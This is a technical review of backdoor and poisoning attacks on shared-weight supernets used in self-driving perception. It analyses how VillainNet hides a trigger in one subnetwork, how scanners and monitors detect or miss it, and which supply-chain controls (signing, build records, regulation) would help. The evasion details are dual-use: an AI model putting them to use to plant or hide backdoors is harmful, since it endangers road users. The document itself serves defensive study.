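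Comparing attacks by granularity is also misleading because the threshold changes. For all three targets, the table lists more detectable subnetworks with FLOP distance than with no distance, even though FLOP distance greatly reduced the worst leaks. When the target was the largest subnetwork, leaving out the distance produced a wide spread of rates and a threshold of 11.7%. With FLOP distance, no sampled subnetwork's rate exceeded 8.5%, so the count at the 11.7% threshold would be zero instead of 66.

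This measure can miss a backdoor when the spread is wide. In an extreme case, exactly half the subnetworks always follow the trigger and the other half behave like a clean supernet. The standard deviation is then 48.33 percentage points, which puts the threshold at 100%. No subnetwork would count as detectable, although a tester with the trigger would find the backdoor in half of all draws on average.

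The rule also doesn't flag unusually low rates. In the attack with only four detectable subnetworks, the average success rate was 1.83%, well below the clean supernet's 3.34%. The published average and variance imply that at least three quarters of the sampled subnetworks were more than two standard deviations below the clean average. Perhaps the training that confined the backdoor also made these subnetworks less likely to assign the attacker's label to images containing the square. A tester with both the trigger and a clean supernet for comparison could notice this difference in almost any subnetwork, so the attack that looks stealthiest by the published measure would be among the easiest to find.

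In practice, testers have neither. Oygenblik and colleagues took the limit of two standard deviations from Neural Cleanse, a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. But Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the triggers it reconstructs for different classes, while the VillainNet measure compares how often subnetworks respond to the real trigger. The paper does not report running any scanner on a poisoned subnetwork.

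### How many subnetworks were there to sample?

The 1,000 subnetworks could have come from a space of 10¹⁹ subnetworks or a space of a few hundred. *CompOFA* (Sahni, Varshini and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of possible subnetworks by making depth and width grow together. Each stage of its supernet can have two narrow layers, three medium ones or four wide ones, so five stages give 3⁵ = 243 subnetworks. If each layer can also have any of three kernel sizes, the number rises to (3² + 3³ + 3⁴)⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

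Oygenblik and colleagues used CompOFA's implementation of the MobileNetV3 supernet unchanged, which suggests that their random draws came from 243 subnetworks. Five of their six targets also follow the CompOFA rule. The "High" target breaks it because two of its stages have medium width but only two layers each. If the random draws also ignored the rule, they came from all 59,049 combinations of depth and width.

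The exception does not prove that they did. Sony uses the same design in its software library, and Sony's *Source code for nnabla_nas.contrib.classification.ofa.networks.ofa_mbv3* (2020) has one setting that switches random draws between the CompOFA space and the full one. A user can also select a subnetwork by hand, and the program doesn't check whether that subnetwork follows the CompOFA rule. If VillainNet's code works the same way, its developers could have targeted an irregular subnetwork while drawing only regular ones.

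The results themselves point in different directions:

- Among 1,000 random draws from 243 subnetworks, the target should appear about four times. But in none of the twelve attacks did the sample contain a subnetwork with a success rate as high as the target's. The researchers must have drawn from a larger space or removed the target from the sample.
- The paper describes sampled subnetworks that need up to about 445 MFLOPs, which only the largest one does. A sample of 1,000 from 59,049 would include it less than 2% of the time, while a sample from 243 would almost always include it. The researchers may have added it by hand, however, because it was one of their benchmarks.

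If the space holds only 243 subnetworks, each would appear about four times in the sample, so the four detectable subnetworks in the stealthiest attack could be a single one counted four times. A tester who never repeated a subnetwork would also cover the whole space in 243 tests and would not need the 748 random draws in the table. The sampling code that Oygenblik and colleagues released should show which space they used.

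### How scanners look for an unknown trigger

Scanners use several kinds of evidence, and each requires something different from the developer. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, compare the main approaches:

- Trigger reconstruction looks for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same answer for almost every image. Neural Cleanse does this for each class and raises an alarm if one class needs a much smaller change than the others.
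- Input perturbation tests each image while the model is in use. STRIP alters the image in several ways and checks whether the prediction changes. If ten altered copies of a picture all produce the label "speed limit", a trigger may be overriding everything else in the picture.
- Activation analysis examines the signals inside the network. ABS stimulates individual units and looks for any that push the output strongly towards one class, while FreeEagle feeds artificial signals into the middle of the network. Another method groups the training images by the signals they produce, which requires the training data.
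- Reference methods train a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. They need many examples of both, which would be expensive for supernets. Training one CompOFA supernet took 493 hours of graphics-processor time, so a thousand would take about 56 years on one processor.

Popovic and colleagues' own scanner, DeBackdoor, reconstructs triggers using only a model's outputs and a few dozen clean images. For a patch trigger, it describes the altered image as

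x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the clean image, p is the pattern and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The search starts with a random patch. At each step it changes a pixel, the shape or the position, and keeps the change if the patch now works better. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that make the patch worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre patch that no single change can improve. This method is called simulated annealing. The whole search takes up to 10,000 steps for each class.

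The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search because it changes only when a predicted label changes. If a new patch raises the probability of "speed limit" for a stop sign from 10% to 30%, the predicted label may stay the same even though the patch has improved. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version of the success rate, the average of 1/(1 + e^(−λδ)) over the test images. δ is the model's output for the attacker's class minus its highest output for any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score changes with δ.

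The published definition calculates δ from probabilities, so δ cannot exceed 1, and with the recommended λ of 0.6 the smooth score could never exceed 65%. But Popovic and colleagues report scores above 99%, so the program probably uses the raw outputs that the network produces before converting them into probabilities.

### Detection rates on traffic signs

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor with six other methods on four image collections. The table below shows the percentage of backdoored German traffic sign classifiers that each method detected. In the first three columns of results, the trigger works on every type of sign. In the last three, it works on only one type, as the sticker did with stop signs in BadNets. A blend is a faint pattern across the whole image, and a filter changes the image's overall appearance.

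| Method | Patch, any sign | Blend, any sign | Filter, any sign | Patch, one type | Blend, one type | Filter, one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 56 | 62 | 34 | 43 | 26 | 13 |
| ANP | 90 | 74 | 53 | 28 | 13 | 14 |
| DF-TND | 23 | 8 | 31 | 19 | 17 | 28 |
| FreeEagle | 99 | 99 | 100 | 89 | 76 | 84 |
| Neural Cleanse | 100 | 100 | 51 | 21 | 33 | 4 |
| STRIP | 97 | 57 | 34 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
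| DeBackdoor | 100 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 76 | 74 |

All seven methods raised false alarms on at most 5% of the clean models. ANP disturbs the network's units and checks for abnormal reactions, and DF-TND reconstructs triggers without clean images.

Neural Cleanse, the source of the two-standard-deviation rule in the VillainNet study, found every patch that worked on all signs but only 21% of those that worked on one type. A car maker that tested only for general triggers could therefore miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs. DeBackdoor and FreeEagle did much better, and FreeEagle outperformed DeBackdoor on filters. Most of the figures for the other methods come from the FreeEagle study rather than from new tests, so differences in procedure may explain some of the smaller gaps.

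DeBackdoor also separated clean from backdoored sign classifiers perfectly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with 2,000 models. The measure used there shows whether backdoored models score higher than clean ones, but a developer with a single model needs a threshold chosen in advance to classify it.

Sign classifiers backdoored with LIRA, a hard-to-see trigger, scored 93.4% on average, or 59.3% when the backdoor gave each class a different wrong answer. Clean classifiers averaged 10.2%. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but a developer who used the paper's standard threshold of 95% would miss many of these backdoors.

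A low threshold can produce false alarms because clean models also have weak points. With handwritten digits, the search found large patches that could turn other numbers into an 8, even in clean models. Similarly, a large enough patch might replace the number on a speed-limit sign with another. A developer can prevent these false alarms by limiting the size of the patch, but the scanner may then miss a large trigger such as a poster.

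### Running a scanner on a supernet

A scanner might miss many of the subnetworks that count as detectable under the VillainNet measure. In the twelve attacks, no sampled subnetwork had a success rate above 82.1%, and in ten of them none reached 50%. With a 95% threshold, DeBackdoor would flag a sampled subnetwork only if its search found a trigger much stronger than the attacker's. Otherwise, the tester would have to find the target subnetwork itself or a very similar one outside the sample.

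The scanner might miss even the target, because the attack's success rate on it was below 95% in nine of the twelve attacks and 76.3% in one. A threshold of 70% would flag all twelve targets if the scanner found the attacker's trigger or an equally good one. It would also have avoided false alarms in DeBackdoor's tests with warped images, where thresholds as low as 49% separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. Whether 70% would work for patches on a supernet is unknown, because Popovic and colleagues did not test any supernets. The closest case in their study is an attack on several separate models, each with its own backdoor. DeBackdoor detected it, but the models did not share weights and the tester did not have to guess which one contained a backdoor.

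Scanning many subnetworks also produces more false alarms. DeBackdoor wrongly flagged 4% of clean sign classifiers when searching for filters. At that rate, 66 independent scans would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Scans of overlapping subnetworks would not be independent, so the real chance may be lower, but a developer can't treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

The time needed depends mainly on how many subnetworks the developer has to cover. A patch search took about 60 seconds per class for a sign classifier on one V100, a graphics processor released in 2017. The German collection has 43 classes, so one model takes about 43 minutes. Searching for all four trigger types in the timing test (patches, blends, warps and LIRA's faint noise) takes about an hour and a half. On one such processor, a complete search would take:

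| Subnetworks to scan | Patches only | All four trigger types |
|---|---|---|
| 3, one each for sun, drizzle and storm | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 66, the average in the VillainNet study | 2 days | 4 days |
| 243, the whole CompOFA space | 7 days | 16 days |
| 1,000, about the size of SuperServe's list | 30 days | 64 days |
| 59,049, any depth with any width | 4.9 years | 10 years |

These are rough estimates because the timed classifier was a vision transformer, a different kind of network from the subnetworks in VillainNet, and because smaller networks take less time. Developers can also divide the work between processors. Eight processors would get through SuperServe's list in four to eight days, which is practical for a carmaker.

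Triggers that affect only one type of sign take much longer to rule out. The scanner has to try each original class with each wrong answer, which means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. At a minute per search, scanning one subnetwork would take about 30 hours. A developer could start with the most dangerous mistakes, such as checking whether a patch can make the network misread a stop sign, which requires only 42 searches.

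### Testing only what the car can run

Random sampling makes sense for a tester who knows nothing about how the supernet will operate, but the car's developer does know. If the selection rule can choose only from a fixed list of subnetworks, the developer can scan them all. For a backdoor to run, an attacker would then have to put it in a subnetwork that the developer scans.

A developer can also choose a supernet with fewer subnetworks. Sahni and colleagues found that their 243 subnetworks offered as good a range of accuracy and speed as the original 10¹⁹ and took half as long to train. They argue that most of the original subnetworks add nothing useful, since speed differences of less than about a millisecond rarely matter. The extra subnetworks also give an attacker more places to hide a backdoor.

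This defence works only if the list includes every subnetwork the car can reach, including those it uses only when a processor overheats or a sensor fails. The developer also has to protect the list from later changes, because an attacker who can edit the selection rule could add a backdoored subnetwork after the tests. If a supernet's selection rule can build new subnetworks while the car is driving, there may be no complete list to test.

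Monitoring inputs while the car drives avoids the search for the right subnetwork, because the monitor always checks the one that is running. STRIP, which works this way, detected 97% of the sign models with a general patch trigger but only 10% of those with a patch that affected one type of sign. It also makes repeated predictions for each image, and the delay would be hardest to accept in a system that uses a supernet to meet tight deadlines. A monitor also finds the backdoor only once the trigger appears on the road, and the car then needs a safe response immediately.

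### Weather triggers and other driving models

DeBackdoor searches for types of trigger described in advance, and Popovic and colleagues did not include rain, fog or darkness. Their closest test used a natural feature of a scene, a green meadow that made a classifier mislabel pictures of rams. DeBackdoor found all of these backdoors, FreeEagle found 62% and Neural Cleanse found none. This is encouraging for weather triggers, which are also natural, but heavy rain changes far more of an image than a meadow behind a ram does.

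A rain search would need a program that draws rain with adjustable density, angle and brightness, so that the scanner could look for the combination that changes the most labels. The scanner could find only rain that the program can draw. It may also be more likely to miss rain that affects only one type of sign, because DeBackdoor found 96% of the filters that affected all signs but 74% of those that affected only one type.

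Scanners might still find an unfamiliar trigger indirectly. Models with triggers that vary from image to image often also respond to a simpler pattern that works on all images, and DeBackdoor detects these models by finding that pattern. A rain backdoor might leave a similar weakness, such as a response to faint grey streaks, but this would need to be tested.

All the scanner results above are for networks that label pictures. Lane detectors output positions instead, and a backdoor could shift a lane any distance to the left or right, so the scanner has no short list of wrong answers to try. The developer could search for any trigger that moves the lane by more than a safe limit, but ordinary errors would make some clean detectors look suspicious. A scanner for lidar networks would have to search through objects of many shapes and sizes to find those that make the network miss a car, and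 a scanner for movement triggers would have to search through sequences of traffic rather than single moments.

Pang reports in *The Dark Side of AutoML* that EVAS, an attack on architecture search that puts a backdoor in the network's architecture, evades defences that inspect a model's parameters or training data. DeBackdoor inspects neither, so it could in principle find the trigger, but none of the eight attacks in its evaluation was architectural. Its search also needs a nearly correct patch to work slightly better than a random one. The strictest detectors built by Langford and colleagues respond only to exact pixel values, so a nearly correct patch would have no effect on them and the search would have nothing to guide it.

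### Repair without finding the trigger

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Pruning deletes units that seem to serve only the backdoor, and fine-tuning continues training on clean data to try to erase it. Both methods need less information than a search for the trigger, but the developer may not be able to tell whether they have worked.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. It almost eliminated the football-triggered backdoor in a vision-language model but only slightly weakened the backdoors in lane detectors and robot path planners.

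Supernets make both methods harder to apply. A unit that helps the backdoor in one subnetwork may be essential to ordinary sign recognition in hundreds of others, so deleting it could harm them all. Fine-tuning one subnetwork also changes others that share its weights, so the developer would have to measure accuracy again across the whole list. If the developer fine-tuned random subnetworks from a large space, they might never select the target. Only changes to the weights it shares with the selected subnetworks could then weaken the backdoor.

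Oygenblik and colleagues call for defences designed for supernets. In a useful experiment, testers would receive several clean and poisoned supernets without being told which were poisoned or what the triggers were. They would also receive a list of the subnetworks the car could run and a fixed computing budget. They could compare scanning the listed subnetworks with fine-tuning them, and report how many backdoors they missed, how many clean supernets they rejected and how much each repair reduced accuracy.

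## The supply chain: observed weaknesses, signing, records and rules

Trustworthy records of who trained a network, on which data and with which code, reduce a developer's need to search it for hidden triggers. Car companies publish little about such records, but some have described their networks, which gives an idea of how far a backdoor in a shared part could spread.

### Shared networks in cars on the road

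Tesla has used a shared backbone in its cars for years. At the company's AI Day in 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of its vision team, described a network called HydraNet, whose heads detect cars, traffic lights, lane lines and other things. According to a transcript, *Tesla AI day 2021*, the engineers liked this layout because it saves computation and let them improve one head without retesting all the others.

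Their training routine also matters for security. They occasionally trained the whole network together. In between, they saved the backbone's features to disk and trained only the heads on them. This heads-only training would leave a backdoor in the backbone's weights unchanged. An attacker could also target the saved features, because a reviewer can't recognise a stop sign in a file of features as they could in a photograph. Both points are inferences from the workflow, not reported attacks.

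According to Tesla's *AI & Robotics* web page, a full build of the Autopilot software includes 48 networks, which take 70,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train. Tesla has since presented its driving software as a single end-to-end network, so its current cars may not match the 2021 layout or the count of 48.

Waymo's robotaxis also share features between tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts the movements of other road users and plans the car's path. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the encoder is for moments when milliseconds matter, such as when an object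 appears from behind a parked car. Waymo (2026) described the two components the same way in August.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. This might remove some backdoors by accident, because the smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs on a set of examples. If none of those examples contains a backdoor's trigger, the smaller model may never learn the response to it.

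Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path. Such a check could stop a dangerous path caused by a backdoor, as long as it doesn't rely on the same features as the planner. It is unclear whether Waymo's check meets that condition, because the decoder that plans the path also produces signals for validating it.

The evidence for mixtures of experts in production cars is weaker. EVMagz reported that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto built its MindVLA driving model with this design, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a successor, MindVLA-o1, also has it. These are product announcements and do not establish which version customers' cars run.

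None of these companies describes a supernet that switches subnetworks while the car is driving. Tesla's engineers chose their backbone from RegNets, a family of networks that offers a good range of trade-offs between speed and accuracy, but they made that choice when they designed the network. A company could use a supernet without announcing it. Public evidence so far confirms that production vehicles use shared backbones and encoders, but run-time switching between subnetworks is known only from research.

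### Malicious files in public model collections

Attackers have uploaded harmful files to public model collections, but the confirmed cases involve malicious code rather than backdoors in a network's weights. The code runs on the computer that opens the file and can, for instance, steal passwords or give the attacker remote access. Software that scans for dangerous commands can find such code but cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, which changes only the network's output.

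Many model files can carry code because they use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, including any harmful ones an attacker has added. More than 55% of the models examined in *Models Are Codes* (2024) used pickle or a format based on it.

The same study ran a detection system for three months on the Chinese company Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face, a large public collection of models. It found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading data sets. Of the models, 76 used a form of pickle and 15 hid their code in a custom layer in Keras, a machine-learning library. The published percentages imply a collection of about 660,000 models, so roughly one in 7,000 was malicious. The first two quarters of 2024 had the highest shares of malicious files. This could reflect a real increase,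 but Hugging Face may also have deleted older malicious files before the scan began.

Childress and colleagues report two more incidents. In December 2022, attackers got a harmful package into PyTorch's nightly test builds, and in February 2024 malware turned up in models on Hugging Face. Their list of real-world incidents also includes the architectural backdoors in a 2024 round of TrojAI, but TrojAI is a benchmark for backdoor detectors, so those examples are not evidence of a real attack.

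Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, found the closest thing to a backdoor seen in public use. In six months it examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some were structures that resemble architectural backdoors, including one in a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx. Childress and colleagues first present the results as real-world evidence of such backdoors, then acknowledge that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches. Some of the findings may be false alarms, since part of the harmless YOLOv5 detector also looks like a backdoor.

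None of these reports identifies a backdoored driving model, in a repository or in a car. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches were for harmful commands and suspicious structures, and a supernet with a VillainNet backdoor contains neither.

### Flaws in the software around the car

Ordinary software vulnerabilities are another kind of weakness. In a study of connected cars published in September 2026, Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues in Gothenburg classified 413 of them, reported between January 2022 and September 2024. About 45% had a high severity rating. The study appeared in *Software Quality Journal*, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*.

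McRae's (2026) news article *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that more than a third of the flaws came from apps, websites and cloud services outside the car. That share had almost tripled since an earlier period, but it describes the mix of reported flaws, not the chance that a given car will be attacked. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same study, adds that only 17 automotive flaws from those years appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

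A second 2026 study, *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, placed 321 flaws, or 49.5% of its data set, outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. The two studies used different data sets and categories, so their percentages do not show a trend.

These flaws matter for backdoors because they could help an attacker reach a model file, a selection rule or a server that holds training data. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which researchers used badly protected interfaces to enter the internal systems of several manufacturers. They retrieved location histories and personal data, but not neural networks. In 2015, researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions through its infotainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker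 with that much control would not need a backdoor to cause a crash, but a backdoor could remain in the car after the manufacturer had fixed the original flaw.

Attackers can also exploit third-party code. Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects related to cars and found 827 libraries with known vulnerabilities. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied similar tools to three open-source driving systems, Autoware, Apollo and openpilot. These tools inspect program code without running it. They give developers useful warnings about libraries, but they can't determine what behavior is encoded in a network's weights.

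### How a signature protects a model file

Model signing lets a carmaker check that a file has not changed since a known person or company signed it. The publisher first runs the file M through a hash function H, which turns any amount of data into a short number called a digest. Changing even one weight produces a different digest. The publisher then signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key:

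s = Sign(private key, H(M))

accept M′ if Verify(public key, H(M′), s) is true

If someone replaces the file on a download site, the new file's digest, H(M′), differs from the original's, H(M), and the check fails. But if the supernet already had a backdoor when the publisher calculated the digest, the publisher has signed the poisoned file, and the signature will be valid on every car.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived private keys, which a thief could use for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that soon expires and signs the file's digest, and the service records the signature in a public log. *Sentry* (2025) adopts Sigstore's format for machine-learning files and argues for checks at every stage, from data sets to the finished service. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), however, the log records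 who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

NVIDIA already signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, according to a company blog post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). This does not show that carmakers check those signatures or sign their own driving networks.

That paper's title refers to a problem with quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart, for example, a weight of 0.731 becomes 0.74. The network may behave almost the same, but its file has a new digest, so the original signature no longer matches. The paper is about language models, but a car developer who shrinks a network for an onboard chip faces the same problem. The developer has to sign the converted file and keep a record that links it to the original. Otherwise,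 an attacker could swap or alter the network during conversion.

The car should check the signature when it installs the model and again at each start, in case someone has changed the stored file. At an assumed hashing speed of 500 megabytes per second, the check would take about 0.06 seconds for the original Once-for-All supernet, which has 7.7 million weights of four bytes each, and about 4.6 seconds for the largest network in the VillainNet tests, which has 571 million. The checking program also needs protection, usually through a key built into the hardware.

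The signature check covers the stored file, so it misses later changes to the copy of the model in the computer's memory. An old model's signature also stays valid, so an attacker could reinstall a version that the manufacturer had withdrawn because of a backdoor. To prevent this, the car needs to reject versions older than the current approved one.

### Records of how a model was made

A build record can reveal tampering that happened before signing. With in-toto, a framework for such records, each production step leaves a signed statement of its inputs and outputs. A verifier can then check whether the expected steps produced the file, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). SLSA, a set of security levels for software production, uses the same form of statement. Its records identify the instructions, the settings, the digests of the components, and the machine or service that did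 the work, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

For a supernet, a useful record would contain the digests of the training program, the data set and the starting weights, plus the random seed and the rule for choosing subnetworks at each training step. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, so developers would have to add some of these details. The record is trustworthy only if nobody who can alter the training can also alter the record. The highest level in the 2021 edition of SLSA addressed this by requiring a sealed build environment and review by two people. The 2023 edition reorganised the levels, so a claim of "Level 3" is ambiguous unless it names the edition.

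A complete record would also let someone else repeat the training and compare the results. Langford and colleagues' experiment produced identical weights, which showed that exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. Retraining a CompOFA supernet would take about two and a half days on eight graphics processors, if the 493 hours of work divide evenly among them. But different hardware or software can introduce small numerical differences, and an exact match would not reveal an attack already present in the recorded program or data. Nobody appears to have tested repeated training as a defence for supernets.

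A bill of materials lists what a product contains. CycloneDX, one of the standard formats, has a version for machine learning that can list models and data sets. A developer who learns that a public supernet is poisoned can use these lists to find every product that includes it. But *Agentic process evidence* points out that such lists describe only what a product contains, not who made a change or whether anyone reviewed it.

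An Internet Engineering Task Force draft proposes connecting these records in a chain of cryptographic statements from the training data to the network's output. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* also cites this draft, which has not been adopted as a standard.

Safetensors, a safe file format, stores weights as plain numbers, so loading them does not run commands the way loading a pickle file can. *PickleBall* (2025) instead aims to make pickle files safer to load. Both approaches protect the computer that loads the file, but neither removes a backdoor from the weights, because the poisoned numbers are also valid. A file of weights also does not include the code that defines the network's structure, where an architectural backdoor would be.

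### One poisoned supernet, from training to the road

An employee of a software supplier could edit a training program so that it confines a backdoor to one subnetwork, as VillainNet does. The program would add the trigger to copies of the images during training and leave the stored data set clean.

A review of the stored images and labels would therefore find nothing wrong, and the bill of materials would correctly list an approved data set. Limits on who can change the training program would be the first obstacle. A second engineer who had to approve every change might ask why the program gives two different labels to the same picture.

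If the employee avoided the review by editing the program directly on the server, a build record could still expose the change, because the digest of the program that ran would differ from that of the approved version. This works only if an independent service makes the record and somebody compares the two digests. The record would not expose a change that the second engineer had approved without understanding it, because the digests would match.

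The supplier then signs the supernet and publishes it in a safe format. The carmaker downloads it, and the signature is valid. The file also passes the checks at installation and start-up, because nobody has changed it since it was signed. The remaining chance to find the backdoor before release is to scan the subnetworks that the car can run.

If the backdoor were discovered only later, the bill of materials would show which vehicle models contained the supernet, and the build record would help investigators find the altered program. The carmaker could replace the weights with a signed update. A carmaker without these records might have to examine every product that could have used the file.

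The outcome changes if the attacker acts at another point:

| Where the attacker acts | Does the car's signature check pass? | Control with the best chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| The data collection, before the supplier receives it | Yes | Review of images and labels; independent test data |
| The supplier's stored data, after approval | Yes | Comparison of the data set's digest with the approved one |
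| The supplier's training program | Yes | Two-person review and an independent build record |
| The download site, after the supplier has signed | Yes, if the carmaker signs without checking first | Signature check at download |
| The carmaker's conversion for an onboard chip | Yes | Record of the conversion; repeating it on another machine |
| The file stored in the car | No | Signature check at start-up |

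The car's own check stops only the last attack. The table covers the case where each control works as intended and the attacker has not stolen a signing key.

### Signing the selection rule as well

A supernet needs more than a signature on its weights, because other files decide which weights run. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in other AI systems, where developers often sign the weights but leave templates and settings unsigned. An attacker can change a model's behaviour through those files. The paper's attack fails if the developer signs the whole release and the system checks all of it when the model runs, but the paper notes that public model collections rarely do this.

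For a car with a supernet, the signed release should include:

- the shared weights and the code that defines the structure
- the selection rule and the list of subnetworks it may choose
- the accuracy and running-time figures that the rule consults
- the statistics stored for each subnetwork, where the design needs them, as in SuperServe

The latency figures are easy to overlook. If a selection rule picks the most accurate subnetwork that can finish in 20 milliseconds, an attacker can leave the rule untouched and change one subnetwork's listed time from 25 milliseconds to 19. The car might then run a subnetwork that it would otherwise have rejected as too slow.

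Signing does not control the conditions the rule responds to. If the rule reacts to rain or a hot processor, the backdoored subnetwork may still run when those conditions occur.

Limiting which subnetworks a car may use makes it practical to scan them all, and also makes an attack harder. If the car's list contains ten of 243 possible subnetworks, an attacker who picks one without knowing the list has only about a 4% chance of choosing a permitted one. An attacker who knows the list can target a subnetwork on it, but that subnetwork will be scanned. The car also has to enforce the list. A small separate program could check each requested subnetwork against the list and switch to a tested one if the requested one isn't there.

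Developers could also delete any weights that no permitted subnetwork uses. For example, if the largest subnetwork is not on the list, some of its extra layers may be unnecessary. Deleting them would prevent an attacker who later changed the rule from running that subnetwork. The remaining weights could still contain a backdoor.

The car should also record which subnetwork was running, the model version and the reason for the last switch, so that an investigator can repeat the right calculation. Without this record, an investigator looking into a crash in a storm might test the subnetwork for dry weather and find nothing wrong with it.

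Oygenblik and colleagues did not test these proposed measures against VillainNet, and the evidence from *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* comes from a different kind of system.

### What the rules require

Vehicle rules mostly require companies to manage cyber risks and protect software updates. The texts that explicitly discuss poisoned models either are voluntary or do not apply directly to most cars.

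| Rule or guidance | Status | Poisoning or model integrity |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it; covers all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Lists software corrupted before an update; no specific mention of poisoned training data |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | Requires protection of update integrity, which would cover a model file |
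| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard, 2021 | General analysis of threats; no specific rules for neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Focuses on AI errors and data quality rather than deliberate attacks |
| EU AI Act | Law, adopted in 2024 | Names data poisoning and model poisoning, but those duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding; software restrictions start with model year 2027 | Restricts suppliers by country, without a test for poisoning |
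| NIST report on adversarial machine learning | Voluntary guidance, 2025 edition | Describes backdoors, poisoning and supply-chain attacks in detail |

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, before authorities approve a new type of vehicle. Its list of threats includes software that someone has manipulated before an update, even though the update process works properly. A poisoned supernet with a valid signature fits that description well. But the regulation does not require manufacturers to keep training records or scan subnetworks, so an assessor would have to recognise the risk with little guidance from the text.

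Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to identify software versions, keep data for checking their integrity and protect updates from tampering. These duties should help against a file that someone swaps on the way to the car, but they would not reveal a backdoor already in the approved version.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives manufacturers and suppliers a process for analysing threats and dividing responsibilities. A carmaker could use it to require build records for a supernet from a supplier, but would have to write that requirement into the contract. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) reports that the study behind *Connected and Exposed* found that many standards do not directly require accountability from third parties, so manufacturers have to rely on contracts and audits.

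In the same Help Net Security article, David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and head of the security company Mayhem, said that carmakers he has spoken to treat Regulation 155 as a report to write rather than a reason to act. He also said that Audi shipped cars with well-known vulnerabilities until at least 2024. This is one expert's account, and his company sells security testing. If he is right, adding the word "poisoning" to the regulation would change little unless authorities also asked for evidence.

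ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the technology more directly, because it covers the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout the AI's life cycle. Its attention to data sets could help a company notice wrong labels. But a safety process that looks for accidental errors can miss an attack that keeps average accuracy high, so a developer would have to combine ISO/PAS 8800 with the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434.

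The most explicit legal language is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires suitable measures against attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components in high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk requirements largely do not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type approval, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 15 therefore gives a good idea of what those rules might require of carmakers.

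The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, restricts certain connection hardware, and software for connectivity and automated driving, from companies with specified links to China or Russia. The hardware restrictions start with model year 2030. A supernet poisoned by an employee of a company without those links would still comply. The rule also exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own purposes and not shared the changes, so it does not cover the public code that a developer might reuse.

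NIST, the US standards institute, gives developers the clearest description of the attacks, but its guidance is voluntary. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, also recommends layers of protection that prioritize safety-critical systems and include ways to detect an attack and recover from it. For a car with a supernet, this would mean keeping an independent braking or path check even when every signature is valid.
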